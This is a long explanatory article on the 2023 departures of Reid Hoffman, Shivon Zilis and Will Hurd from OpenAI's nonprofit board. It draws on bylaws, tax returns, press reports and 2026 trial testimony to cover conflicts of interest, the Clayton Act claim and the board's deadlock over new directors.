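# The departures of Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd from OpenAI's board in 2023

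## OpenAI's board before the 2023 departures

OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, began 2023 with nine directors on the board of the charity that controlled it. Three of them, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, then left. Their departures became public between March and July, and the board did not replace them. On 17 November, four of the remaining six directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned to the job within two weeks.

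### How a charity came to control a company

Altman, Elon Musk and a small group of researchers and engineers founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) attributed the choice to a belief that a public charity would best serve its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The term refers to highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Musk sat on the board and pledged $1 billion in donations, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2025).

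Altman first outlined the board in a November 2015 email to Musk, which OpenAI (2024) later published. He proposed that the two of them and the researcher Ilya Sutskever be directors, and that the board elect two outsiders by majority vote. The bylaws would also require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, but the bylaws the board adopted the following January contain no such clause.

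By early 2017 the founders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, which capped what investors and employees could earn. Microsoft later invested $13 billion, according to Fortune (2023).

In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022 (the Form 990, which US charities file every year and which lists their directors), the OpenAI charity reported that it controlled OpenAI LP through the partnership's general partner. The general partner, a small company wholly owned by the charity, had the power to run the partnership. The charity itself had only two employees and $44,485 in revenue that year.

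OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which covered one of the group's companies, put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit and warned investors that the company might never make one. Investors also had no seat on the board, as The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* pointed out after Sam Altman's firing. But the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine argued, as Fortune reported, that Microsoft's money gave it implicit control.

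### What the directors could do

The charity's early bylaws are public because OpenAI attached them to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general. Under the bylaws, which took effect on 4 January 2016, the board managed everything the charity did, elected its officers each year, and could remove any officer with or without cause. The president was the chief executive, so the directors could hire and fire Altman.

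The directors were also the charity's only members. Members of a nonprofit have votes somewhat like those of shareholders, and OpenAI's bylaws gave them the exclusive right to elect and remove directors, set the number of seats and amend the bylaws. The board therefore chose its own directors, and no investor or donor had a vote.

The numbers work out as follows for a board of nine and a board of six.

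| Matter | Rule in the 2016 bylaws | Nine directors | Six directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quorum for a board meeting | Majority of directors then in office | 5 | 4 |
| Votes to pass a decision at a meeting | Majority of directors present | 3 to 5, depending on attendance | 3 or 4, depending on attendance |
| Board decision without a meeting | Written consent of every director | 9 | 6 |
| Members' decision without a meeting, such as removing a director | Written consent of a majority of members | 5 | 4 |

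The quorum was based on the number of directors in office, not the number of authorized seats, so empty seats lowered it. The bylaws said the members "may" fill a vacancy but set no deadline. Any two directors could call a special meeting by giving each director 48 hours' notice by phone or email. The board could dismiss the chief executive only at such a meeting or by unanimous written consent. A majority of the members could remove a director in writing, without a meeting and without telling the other members beforehand.

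These rules may have changed by 2023. The 2016 bylaws allow at most seven directors, and OpenAI had nine, so the members presumably amended them. The certificate of incorporation seems to have changed too. The original, from December 2015, refers to funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology, while Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes a purpose clause about AGI benefiting all of humanity. The original also stated that the corporation "shall not have any members", but the bylaws provided for members within a month.

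Decent evidence suggests that the main rules stayed in force. In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, OpenAI's charity confirmed that its directors were still its only members and that they elected the board. The evidence on the voting threshold is thinner. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor hired by Musk's lawyers as an expert witness, concluded that a simple majority of the nonprofit board could fire the chief executive until October 2025, according to *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) in the trade newsletter Shopifreaks.

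### What the directors could own

When OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in 2019, it allowed a minority of directors to hold financial stakes but barred those directors from votes in which investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Fortune (2023) overstated this restriction when it reported, three days after Sam Altman's firing, that no director may hold a financial interest in OpenAI.

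The 2023 return also counts against Fortune's version. In it, OpenAI disclosed that three of the thirteen officers and directors it named took part in a pay scheme of profits interests, a kind of equity, in a related company. All but two of the thirteen sat on the board at some point that year, so at least one director or former director had a stake.

The rules on directors' outside businesses were looser. The 2016 bylaws allowed a contract between OpenAI and a director's own company if the directors without an interest in it knew the facts and a majority of them approved it in good faith, or if its terms were fair to OpenAI. The director with the interest still counted toward the quorum. OpenAI also had a written conflict-of-interest policy with yearly disclosure, but on enforcement it said only that the secretary reminded directors and officers of the policy once a year and answered questions.

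Zilis testified in spring 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a charity to a business. She said the board had considered a large energy deal with Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had a financial interest, according to *Musk v. Altman*, a local news report by Piedmont Exedra. The board knew about both interests and neither man voted, but Zilis still thought the deal was "super out of left field".

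### The nine

In its tax return for 2022, OpenAI reported nine voting directors at the end of the year, six of them independent. Most of the dates in the table below come from *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, which Loeber compiled from archived web pages, LinkedIn profiles and tax returns the day after Sam Altman was fired.

| Director | Position at the start of 2023 | On the board since |
|---|---|---|
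| Sam Altman | Employee; chief executive | December 2015 |
| Greg Brockman | Employee; president and chairman of the board | 2017 |
| Ilya Sutskever | Employee; chief scientist | 2017 |
| Reid Hoffman | Outside director; venture capitalist, co-founder of LinkedIn | March 2018 |
| Adam D'Angelo | Outside director; chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora | April 2018 |
| Tasha McCauley | Outside director; technology entrepreneur | 2018 |
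| Shivon Zilis | Outside director; worked for Musk's companies | 2019 or 2020 |
| Will Hurd | Outside director; former Republican congressman and CIA officer | May 2021 |
| Helen Toner | Outside director; Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | September 2021 |

OpenAI estimated that its outside directors each spent about three hours a week on the charity's business. A related company paid Zilis and Hurd $75,000 each in 2022, while the other four outside directors received no pay.

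Hoffman was one of OpenAI's first donors. According to his LinkedIn profile, he joined the board a month after Musk left it, but Loeber found no announcement giving an official reason for his appointment. OpenAI announced Hurd's appointment in May 2021, describing him as someone who understood both AI and public policy.

Of the three, Zilis had the most complicated history with OpenAI. Brockman once offered her the job of chief operating officer. She testified that the role made little sense for an organization without products, and that she instead offered to advise it unpaid for ten hours a week. She met Musk through OpenAI, went to work for him, and by 2017 was relaying messages between him and the other founders.

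When Musk left, Zilis asked him whether she should stay "close and friendly to keep information flowing" or pull back, and he preferred that she stay close. Altman later invited her to join the board. She said she accepted because few people in the world wanted to pursue AGI for the benefit of humanity.

In July 2022, Zilis told Altman and Brockman that Musk was the father of her twins, when a news outlet was about to publish the story. The board considered whether she could remain a director and decided she could. She testified that she did not discuss her OpenAI work with Musk while she was on the board.

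### Two earlier exits over conflicts

Directors had left the board before, "often citing conflicts of interest", according to the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*. Two of those departures differ greatly in how well the evidence supports the stated reason.

Musk resigned in February 2018. OpenAI said at the time that he was leaving to avoid a potential future conflict of interest, because his car company, Tesla, was doing more and more AI work. Journalists later reported a power struggle in which Musk proposed to take over and the others refused. OpenAI eventually gave a similar account, in which Musk demanded majority equity, absolute control and the chief executive's post in the autumn of 2017, and the others turned him down. In January 2018 he told them that OpenAI would certainly fail unless it merged into Tesla.

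OpenAI published that account while Musk was suing it, and it chose which emails to print. But the emails were written at the time, and in one from September 2017, Zilis told Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about holding 50 to 60 percent. The conflict with Tesla was also real. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer questioned Zilis about emails in which Musk considered poaching OpenAI staff for the carmaker. The official reason was therefore true, but it left out the quarrel.

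Holden Karnofsky's reason for leaving appears to be much less disputed than Musk's. He joined the board in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker he led, gave OpenAI $30 million. He left in the autumn of 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start the rival AI company Anthropic with her brother Dario.

Loeber infers that Karnofsky picked Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, to take over his seat. Karnofsky may well have suggested her, but under the 2016 bylaws he could not have given her the seat himself, because electing a director required a majority of the members' votes.

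When Musk and Karnofsky left, the board quickly had new members in place. Hoffman joined a month after Musk left, and D'Angelo joined a month after that. Toner joined before Karnofsky's name came off the website.

### A poor public record

It is hard to establish who sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board and when, especially for Zilis. An OpenAI blog post of 11 March 2019 lists her as a director, but the company's new homepage, published the same day, listed Sue Yoon instead. The yearly returns collected on ProPublica's *Openai Inc* show Yoon but not Zilis for 2019, and Zilis for the first time in 2020. Court reporting of her testimony also dates her service from 2020.

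The later date is more likely. OpenAI's returns generally list everyone who served at any point in the year (the 2021 return lists both Karnofsky and Toner), so a director who started in March 2019 should appear in the 2019 return. The blog post may have been premature or wrong.

The filings are also incomplete, though. Hoffman is missing from the return for 2018, the year he joined according to his LinkedIn profile. Karnofsky is missing from the list of directors in the registration form that California received in August 2017, five months after he joined.

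Loeber's archived pages show that OpenAI's website named directors in March 2019 and replaced Karnofsky's name with Toner's in the autumn of 2021. This contradicts Forbes, which reported after Altman's firing that OpenAI first posted its directors' names on its website in July 2023. The Forbes passage is preserved in Lifeboat Foundation's *These Are The People That Fired OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. Forbes may have been looking at a single page that gained a list of names that month.

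OpenAI offered its governing documents on request in its 2022 return, but in the next one it offered nothing "except as required by law".

The 2023 tax return gives exact last days for the three directors. Zilis's and Hurd's are weeks earlier than the publicly known dates. Hoffman's falls between January, the date on his LinkedIn profile, and the March press reports of his departure.

| Director | Date in Loeber's timeline | Last day as director in the 2023 return |
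|---|---|---|
| Reid Hoffman | January 2023 (LinkedIn); press reports in March | 6 February 2023 |
| Shivon Zilis | 23 March 2023 | 25 February 2023 |
| Will Hurd | 13 July 2023 | 31 May 2023 |

Altman signed the return under penalty of perjury on 13 November 2024, which makes it the best evidence of when each seat formally became vacant. According to its dates, the board had seven members before the press reported any departure, and six by the start of June.

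## March 2023: Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis leave

Reid Hoffman announced on 3 March 2023 that he was leaving OpenAI's board. According to OpenAI's tax return, his term as a director had ended 25 days earlier. News of Shivon Zilis's exit came about three weeks after his announcement, when she had already been gone for almost a month. Hoffman explained his departure publicly at the time, but Zilis's explanation came out only in 2026, in court.

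### Hoffman's stated reason

Hoffman gave his reasons in a LinkedIn post. He was a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, which was funding companies that bought OpenAI's tools. Reuters named one of them, Tome, which makes presentation software. Hoffman had begun to wonder whether his board seat might "look like it's leading to differential economic advancement", as NECN quoted him. He wrote that OpenAI had been careful to avoid conflicts so far, and that by leaving he could "proactively put to rest any downstream potential issues".

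*AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards* (Meyer, 2023) reports that Hoffman also mentioned Inflection AI in the post. He had co-founded Inflection with Mustafa Suleyman the year before. The company made a chatbot called Pi and was developing language models to compete with OpenAI's. But the press coverage, including Gulf News' *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman stepping down from OpenAI board*, put Greylock's investments first.

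Hoffman and OpenAI appeared to part on friendly terms. Hoffman called himself OpenAI's "ally", and Altman replied on Twitter that he looked forward "to much more collaboration in the future!"

All this is first-hand evidence of the reason Hoffman wanted to give for leaving, but weaker evidence of whose idea it was to leave. He wrote "I started to wonder", which implies that the idea was his own.

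### Did Altman push him out?

Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023), published two days after Altman's firing in November, gave a different account. Unnamed people familiar with the situation said that Altman had asked Hoffman to leave and was adamant about it, and that Hoffman was unhappy. One of them said Hoffman had played down his role at Inflection, telling people he had helped create it largely as a favor to Suleyman. Hoffman declined to comment through a spokeswoman, and Altman did not respond.

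Semafor's sources may have been well placed, but readers cannot tell how they knew, or whether they were closer to Hoffman or to Altman. Semafor got at least one detail wrong, since it dated Altman's request to the spring and Hoffman had left by 6 February.

Musk's lawsuit provides better support for part of the story. His lawyers submitted news articles and interviews with Hoffman. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) says that in them Hoffman "suggests he was unhappy about resigning". This is a judge's paraphrase of exhibits chosen by one side. It attributes the unhappiness to Hoffman himself but does not confirm that Altman insisted.

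Altman could not have removed Hoffman alone, because the 2016 bylaws required the votes of five of the nine members. If Altman did press him to leave, Hoffman could have refused and made the others vote. He may have preferred a quiet exit to a fight he might lose, or he may have accepted that his conflict of interest was real. Most likely, Hoffman had a real conflict, would have preferred to manage it while staying on the board, and left because Altman wanted him to.

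### How serious were Hoffman's conflicts?

Hoffman had three business ties that could pull against his duty to OpenAI, and they raise different problems.

The Greylock tie is the mildest. A director who invests in OpenAI's customers might want them to get low prices or early access to new models. Hoffman sat on Tome's board, so the bylaws' rule on contracts with a director's own company would have covered a contract with Tome fairly well. It would have worked less well for decisions that affected every customer at once, such as pricing. In the week of Hoffman's post, OpenAI announced a price of about a fifth of a cent for roughly 750 words of text. Such a price cut helps all of Greylock's companies that build on OpenAI, but leaves the board no contract to review.

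Inflection posed a more serious conflict of interest, because a director learns things that a competitor would like to know, such as what a company plans to release and how much money it is raising. A director who also works for a competitor cannot forget this information while working there.

Hoffman joined the board of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, in 2017, before he joined OpenAI's. While he was on both boards, he owed a duty to each company when they negotiated. Microsoft had recently agreed to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI when he left. Reuters and NECN mentioned his seat on Microsoft's board, but neither reported that he gave it as a reason for leaving OpenAI's.

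Recusal, meaning that a director stays out of a discussion or vote because of a conflict of interest, would probably have been enough for deals with Microsoft or Tome. It is less clear whether it would have been enough for Inflection. The governance experts whom Meyer interviewed in December 2023 disagreed about similar cases, including Hoffman's seat on Microsoft's board and arrangements at Meta and Alphabet, and their arguments also apply here.

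Douglas Chia of Rutgers Law School said boards usually let a director with a conflict of interest stay, and ask them to leave the room when the conflict becomes relevant. David Berger, a Silicon Valley lawyer, added that companies often invite such directors because they know the industry well. The Semafor article made a similar case for Hoffman, arguing that he had little reason to leak secrets or sabotage OpenAI because he was rich and well known enough that Inflection's failure would hardly have hurt him. It also said he had more experience of running companies through crises than most of the board.

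Nell Minow of ValueEdge Advisors, however, doubted that recusal from particular briefings or votes could solve the problem, because AI "issues concern every aspect of operations and strategy". Charles Elson, founding director of a corporate governance center at the University of Delaware, said that a director cannot compete with the company on whose board he sits.

Minow's argument is even stronger for OpenAI than for Microsoft. Microsoft sells many things besides AI, so a director could miss the AI discussions and still be useful, but OpenAI's board had little else to discuss. Hoffman could also have used what he learned there to help Inflection without meaning to, even though he lacked a financial motive, as Semafor stressed. Resigning was safer, though he had apparently been involved with both competing companies for some months without any public sign of harm.

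### The director who stayed

Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board despite a conflict of interest that looked at least as awkward. He ran Quora, whose product Poe let people use several companies' chatbots, including ones based on OpenAI's models. Poe was therefore both a customer of OpenAI and a competitor of ChatGPT. Loeber thought this conflict was more direct than Hoffman's and argued that D'Angelo should have resigned when he began working on Poe.

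D'Angelo's conflict of interest was more direct than the one Hoffman gave as his reason for leaving, since Hoffman's firm invested in OpenAI's customers and D'Angelo was the chief executive of one. But Inflection was developing models to rival OpenAI's, while Poe mostly gave people access to models that others had made. D'Angelo therefore had less use for OpenAI's research secrets than Inflection did, though plans for ChatGPT would have been valuable to him.

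At the end of November 2023, Altman wrote that D'Angelo had always been clear about the potential conflict, had recused himself when appropriate and had offered to leave. Altman had reasons to be gracious, since he had just returned to his job and D'Angelo was the only remaining director from the old board. Even so, he was saying publicly that OpenAI had found recusal good enough for a director whose company competed with ChatGPT.

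If so, investments in OpenAI's customers cannot by themselves explain why Hoffman had to leave. Inflection better explains why the directors were treated differently. Alternatively, the board may never have applied a consistent rule, and the outcome may have depended on what Altman wanted and how hard each director resisted.

### The antitrust claim over Hoffman's two seats

Musk later claimed in court that Hoffman's overlapping board seats were illegal. He sued OpenAI in August 2024, and in November he amended the complaint to add Microsoft, Hoffman and others as defendants. One of the new claims relied on Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US antitrust law that forbids the same person from being a director or officer of two competing corporations at once. A violation doesn't require proof that the overlap did any damage, because the law aims to remove the temptation for competitors to coordinate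 or share secrets.

Section 8, as the court quoted it, covers any two competing corporations above certain financial thresholds, whether or not they are publicly traded. Meyer seems to have been mistaken when he reported in 2023 that it applied only to publicly traded companies and so did not cover OpenAI.

In their *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2024), Musk's lawyers Marc Toberoff and Jaymie Parkkinen argued that Microsoft and OpenAI had been competitors "at all relevant times". They asked the court to bar further overlap between the boards and the use of information gained through it. The motion also covered Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft employee who attended OpenAI's board as a non-voting observer from November 2023 to July 2024.

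OpenAI answered that Hoffman and Templeton had both left, so there was nothing left to stop. The U.S. Department of Justice and the FTC disputed that argument in their *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025), though they took no position on the facts. They said a resignation alone does not end a Section 8 case, because the company could do the same thing again and might still hold the other company's secrets. Fortune (2025) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers also had "significant concerns" about Hoffman and Templeton at a hearing in February 2025.

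A month later she dismissed the claim anyway, because of when the two had left. If a director resigns after someone sues, the court can still hear the case, since otherwise defendants could escape a suit by stopping for a while. But Hoffman had left OpenAI's board about a year and a half before the motion, and Templeton had given up the observer's seat four months before Musk added the claim. Because there was no overlap when Musk added it, he lacked standing, the right to bring the claim. His lawyers argued that Hoffman's unhappiness about leaving was a sign he might return, but the judge did not think that regret amounted to a real threat.

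The lawyers also suggested a third reason for Hoffman's resignation, that antitrust regulators were suspicious, but the judge found no concrete evidence for it.

She never decided whether the overlap had been illegal. One obstacle for Musk would have been that the law gives a director a year to leave if the two companies become competitors only after his election. If Microsoft and OpenAI began to compete seriously only when ChatGPT was released in November 2022, Hoffman left well within the year.

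In April 2025 Musk opposed Hoffman's attempt to get out of a related claim under California's unfair competition law, according to MLex's *Musk calls dismissal of Microsoft defendants from OpenAI litigation 'unwarranted'* (2025). In May Musk's lawyers still listed Section 8 and named Hoffman as a defendant in the *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), perhaps to preserve the dismissed claim for an appeal. By then the judge had said she would pause everything outside the core of the case.

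### Why Zilis resigned

Zilis left without public explanation. The first report, The Information's *Shivon Zilis, Musk Associate, Leaves OpenAI Board*, relied on one unnamed person and her LinkedIn profile. It noted that Musk, her boss at the brain-implant company Neuralink, had been criticizing OpenAI, but did not say that was why she left.

Benzinga's *Mother Of Musk Twins Resigns From OpenAI* repeated speculation that Zilis left because of the quarrel between Musk and Altman. Some commentators thought she left because Musk was the father of her twins, but that doesn't explain the timing well, since the board had known about it since July 2022 and had kept her.

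The 2026 trial produced much better evidence, the best of which is a set of text messages that Zilis sent to a friend. *Musk’s biggest loyalist became his biggest liability*, a court report for The Verge by Lopatto (2026), quotes the messages. Zilis wrote, "Have to resign OpenAI board btw," and explained that "E's [Musk's] effort has become well-known". She added that nothing could be done when the father of her children "starts a competitive effort and will recruit out of OpenAI".

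Gold quoted the same messages in a CNN report, *How a mother of Elon Musk's children became a key witness*. Hinchliffe (2026) also quoted them in *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood*, and added that Zilis told her friend she was "bummed" about leaving. Zilis wrote the texts privately, around the time of the events and long before the lawsuit, so she had little reason to invent a motive.

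According to Lopatto, Zilis said under oath in a deposition before the trial that Altman had called and told her he had heard that Musk was starting "a competitive venture". She replied that if it was true, "this is the time to resign". On the witness stand in May 2026, she no longer remembered the call.

The only detailed account of that testimony is the article by Lopatto, who plainly did not trust Zilis as a witness. But the deposition version fits both the texts and the timing. Zilis's last day was 25 February, and Musk started his AI company, xAI, in March. Rumors about his plans could easily have reached Altman a few weeks earlier.

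Semafor's sources said Altman insisted that Hoffman leave, whereas Zilis said that he passed on what he had heard and she offered to resign before he asked.

The reported testimony does not settle how long Zilis had known about Musk's plans. OpenAI alleged that she learned of them before they were public, while she was still a director. Her words "if that's true" suggest that Altman's news surprised her, but the text about an effort that "has become well-known" suggests that she already knew. The timing matters because Zilis voted early in 2023 to approve Microsoft's $10 billion investment. If she knew about Musk's project by then, she took part in one of the board's biggest decisions with an undisclosed tie to a future competitor.

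### Why the board kept her in 2022

The directors had always known that Zilis worked for Musk. But they did not learn until July 2022 that he was the father of her twins, born in 2021, because she had signed a confidentiality agreement, according to Gold.

The witnesses disagreed about how OpenAI's leaders learned the news. Zilis testified that she called Altman right after telling her father, and Piedmont Exedra reported that she told Brockman as well. Brockman testified that he found out from media reports.

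Brockman also explained why Zilis stayed on the board. He said that she had described her relationship with Musk as "platonic" and that the board had accepted this. He said he learned only later that there was more to it.

Lopatto called OpenAI's leaders "incredibly naive" for keeping Zilis. That judgment benefits from hindsight, because in the summer of 2022 Musk did not yet have an AI company set up to compete with OpenAI, although Tesla did AI work. Holden Karnofsky had also left the board in 2021, when his wife was helping to start Anthropic. Both cases are consistent with an informal rule that directors could stay until a family tie connected them to a direct competitor. Zilis seems to have applied that rule to herself in February 2023.

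### Did Zilis pass information to Musk?

OpenAI argued at the trial that Zilis had acted as an informant for Musk, according to AInauten's *Shivon Zilis, mother of Elon Musk’s children, testifies in lawsuit against OpenAI*. There is strong evidence that she was one before she joined the board. In August 2017, for example, she wrote that Musk had put a $5 million donation on hold and that OpenAI would probably realize this that week. Musk told Brockman and Sutskever about the hold more than a week later.

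Around the same time, Musk apparently suggested that Zilis and two of his other aides join OpenAI's board to give him control of the charity. Zilis told one of the aides that she had not told OpenAI about the idea. Altman might have hesitated to invite her onto the board if he had known about it.

The evidence is thinner for her years on the board. When asked whether funneling information to Musk was part of her job as a director, Zilis said "Certainly not", according to California Insider (2026). OpenAI's lawyer showed her a text she had sent Musk saying that Microsoft was not in control under its deal with OpenAI. She said she could see the message but "it's not in my neurons". Lopatto and Field (2026) reported the exchange in The Verge's live blog but gave no date for the text. It could concern Microsoft's first investment, in 2019, when Zilis may not yet have been a director.

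Zilis recalled some things at trial that she had not recalled in her deposition, and OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy remarked that her "long-lost memories have been recovered". Lopatto noticed that the recovered memories tended to favor Musk. Zilis had a stake in the outcome as Musk's partner and as a former co-plaintiff, who had dropped out before the trial at her own request.

Zilis's vote for the 2023 Microsoft deal counts in her favor, because Musk has called that deal the moment when OpenAI's founders "stole the charity". A director carrying out his wishes would have been more likely to vote no, unless he came to object to it only later. The vote does not rule out that she told him about the deal. OpenAI showed that Zilis had been Musk's source inside the organization, but its case that she remained one as a director rests largely on inference.

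In May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, and Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The jury therefore did not have to decide whether Zilis was truthful or why she resigned.

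## July to November 2023: Will Hurd leaves and the seats stay empty

Will Hurd left OpenAI's board to run for president. In *I Was on the Board of OpenAI* (2024), an opinion piece for Politico Magazine, he wrote that he stepped down on 1 June 2023, though OpenAI's tax return lists the date as 31 May. He launched his campaign for the Republican nomination on 22 June. His exit from the board became public only on 13 July, when Bloomberg Law published *OpenAI Loses Director With Exit of Republican Hopeful Hurd* (2023).

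Hurd seems to have been exploring a run while he was still a director. Weissert (2023) noted in *Former CIA officer Will Hurd launches Republican presidential campaign* that Hurd had visited Iowa and New Hampshire, which vote early in the primaries, in the months before the launch. He left the race on 9 October but did not return to the board.

### Did the law force Hurd to resign?

US tax law did not clearly require Hurd to leave. OpenAI, Inc. is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which exempts charities from income tax on the condition that they stay out of election campaigns. According to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) page *Frequently asked questions about the ban on political campaign intervention*, a charity may not take part in any campaign for or against a candidate for public office, or publish or distribute statements for that purpose. A charity that breaks the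 rule can lose its tax exemption and owe extra taxes, according to *The Restriction of Political Campaign Intervention by Section 501(c)(3) Tax-Exempt Organizations*, an archived guidance page.

But the rule applies to the charity, not to its directors as private individuals. The IRS says that a charity's leaders may express political views "if they are speaking for themselves as individuals", but not in the charity's official publications or at its official functions. A minister, for example, can support a candidate at a campaign event but not at a church service.

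The Journal of Accountancy describes a university president who endorsed a candidate in his column in the alumni newsletter. Although he had paid for the space himself, the IRS held the university responsible because the newsletter was an official publication. In less obvious cases, the IRS considers all the facts and circumstances, an approach that *Rev. Rul. 2007-41* (2007) illustrates with 21 examples.

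None of this guidance requires a director to resign before running for office, but the campaign rule gave Hurd and OpenAI a good reason to part. If he had stayed, OpenAI would have had to keep its website, events and staff out of his campaign for months while he talked to voters about AI. A related company had also paid him in 2022, and people would have questioned further payments to a candidate.

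### Altman's proposed donation

Altman seems to have hoped that Hurd would come back. In a deposition unsealed in January 2026 and quoted by Heath (2026) in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, Helen Toner said Altman wanted to give what she believed was several hundred thousand dollars to Hurd's campaign, "while still expecting him to come back onto the board". She recalled that the money would have been Altman's own. He dropped the idea after she, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo told him it seemed very inappropriate.

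The proposal almost certainly dates from 2023. Heath places it during Hurd's talks to join the board, which cannot be right. Hurd joined in May 2021 and Toner that September, so she could not have objected as a director before he arrived. "Come back" also implies that he had left the board or was about to leave.

A personal donation would probably not have broken the tax rule, because the money would not have come from the charity. Toner objected because outside directors are supposed to supervise the chief executive, and Hurd could hardly have done that freely if Altman had paid for part of his campaign. She called the idea a sign of "total disregard for the board's independence".

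If Altman was expecting Hurd back, he had little reason to hurry to fill that seat. This does not explain why Reid Hoffman's and Shivon Zilis's seats stayed empty too.

### Hurd's views on AI

Hurd described his time on the board in the Politico piece, published in January 2024. He wrote that he was "freaked out" by OpenAI's briefing on the model later called GPT-4, and that only one other briefing in his more than two decades in national security had affected him that way. Toner testified that the board saw a demonstration of GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, so Hurd was probably describing that meeting or one soon after it.

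Hurd thought GPT-4 was a first step toward AGI, and he compared the damage AGI could do to that of nuclear weapons. He wrote that a "supermajority" of the board's conversations during his time there were about safety and making AI follow human intentions, and he did not accuse OpenAI of carelessness.

Hurd wanted developers of powerful models to get a permit from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) before releasing them. The White House would first define "powerful", mainly by how much a system can decide and do on its own. He dismissed President Biden's executive order on AI as little more than a request that companies tell the government when they were doing something interesting. NIST mostly develops standards and does not license products, so issuing permits would have been a very different role for it.

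He also wanted courts to apply existing laws to AI without special exemptions, and AI companies to pay the creators whose work they use. The Hill's *Hurd says he was ‘freaked out’ by briefing while on OpenAI board* focused on the permits and the call for guardrails. His proposals are stricter than one might expect from a pro-business Republican, and they suggest that the board lost a director who took the risks seriously, whatever his relationship with Altman.

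### Why the board appointed nobody

Days after Altman's firing, Metz, Mickle and Isaac reported in The New York Times that the board had vetted four candidates for one seat and could not agree on any of them. Their sources, two unnamed people familiar with the board's deliberations, said the stalemate had hardened the divide separating Altman and Brockman from the other directors.

According to Heath, OpenAI considered four AI safety experts for the board: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. They may be the four unnamed candidates in the Times story. Toner testified in her deposition that Altman generally proposed people with "more of a commercial startup background". She agreed that he had dragged his feet over adding a safety expert and had contributed significantly to the deadlock.

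Semafor reported in November 2023 that Altman had been trying to add directors. This is consistent with Toner's testimony, because Altman could have wanted new directors while resisting the ones she preferred. TBPN Digest (2025) reports that he and Brockman repeatedly blocked safety candidates, including Cotra, but it misspells both Cotra's and McCauley's names and adds little to the sworn evidence.

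One of Altman's candidates was Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce. McCauley testified that D'Angelo had interviewed Taylor. She thought Taylor himself might have raised a concern about having known Altman for a long time, but she was visibly unsure of her memory. Taylor joined the board anyway, as its chair, when Altman returned in November 2023.

Toner and McCauley both voted to fire Altman, so they had an interest in blaming him for the stalemate. Altman also had a reasonable case for adding directors with commercial experience. Hoffman had left, ChatGPT had turned OpenAI into a large consumer business, and D'Angelo was the only remaining outside director who ran a technology company. Even Sutskever, who also voted for the firing, said in his October 2025 deposition that the board was inexperienced "in board matters". But with three empty seats,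 the board could have added both a safety expert and an executive. The directors' failure to agree on that compromise suggests that they cared about how the new directors would vote, as well as what they knew.

### The attempt to remove D'Angelo

Conflicts of interest made the search harder, because many potential directors were involved with other AI companies. Toner testified that the board discussed this several times between the summer of 2022 and April 2023 and decided that directors could not be closely involved with a company training its own advanced language models to compete with OpenAI's.

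That standard would have excluded Hoffman, whose company Inflection was training such models, but not D'Angelo, whose chatbot service Poe used models made by others. Hoffman's case may have prompted the standard. In October 2022, Sutskever wrote to Altman and Brockman that he felt "betrayed" by Hoffman's decision to found a direct competitor.

Toner was therefore surprised when Altman emailed the board in April 2023 to say that D'Angelo's conflict had grown too large and he should step down. She replied that D'Angelo met the standard they had agreed on. Brockman then gave a different reason, saying that D'Angelo's role as both customer and director was making communication difficult inside the company. Toner persuaded Altman to talk to D'Angelo before going further.

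She later learned that Altman had either never had the conversation or had complained only that Poe used models from Anthropic. She concluded that Altman and Brockman had been "searching for an excuse", because D'Angelo had become a more active director.

Toner's account of their motives is only her opinion, but the dispute took place largely by email, so OpenAI could have contradicted her if she had made it up. Her account is also hard to reconcile with Altman's praise that November for how D'Angelo had handled the conflict.

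### Three against three

Hurd's departure left six directors. Under the 2016 bylaws, appointing another then required four votes, so three directors could block any candidate, and a tied vote left the seat empty.

Altman and Brockman were on one side of the dispute, and D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner appear to have been on the other. Sutskever had the deciding vote. If he had backed a safety candidate, the outside directors would have had a four-to-two majority. If he sided with Altman and Brockman, the board was split three to three. The board may never have voted formally, since boards often drop a candidate when some directors clearly object.

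In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Altman had brought this on himself. He counted five of the original nine directors, not including Sutskever, as loyal to Altman, and called it a "truly epic level of incompetence" to let three of them leave without replacing them.

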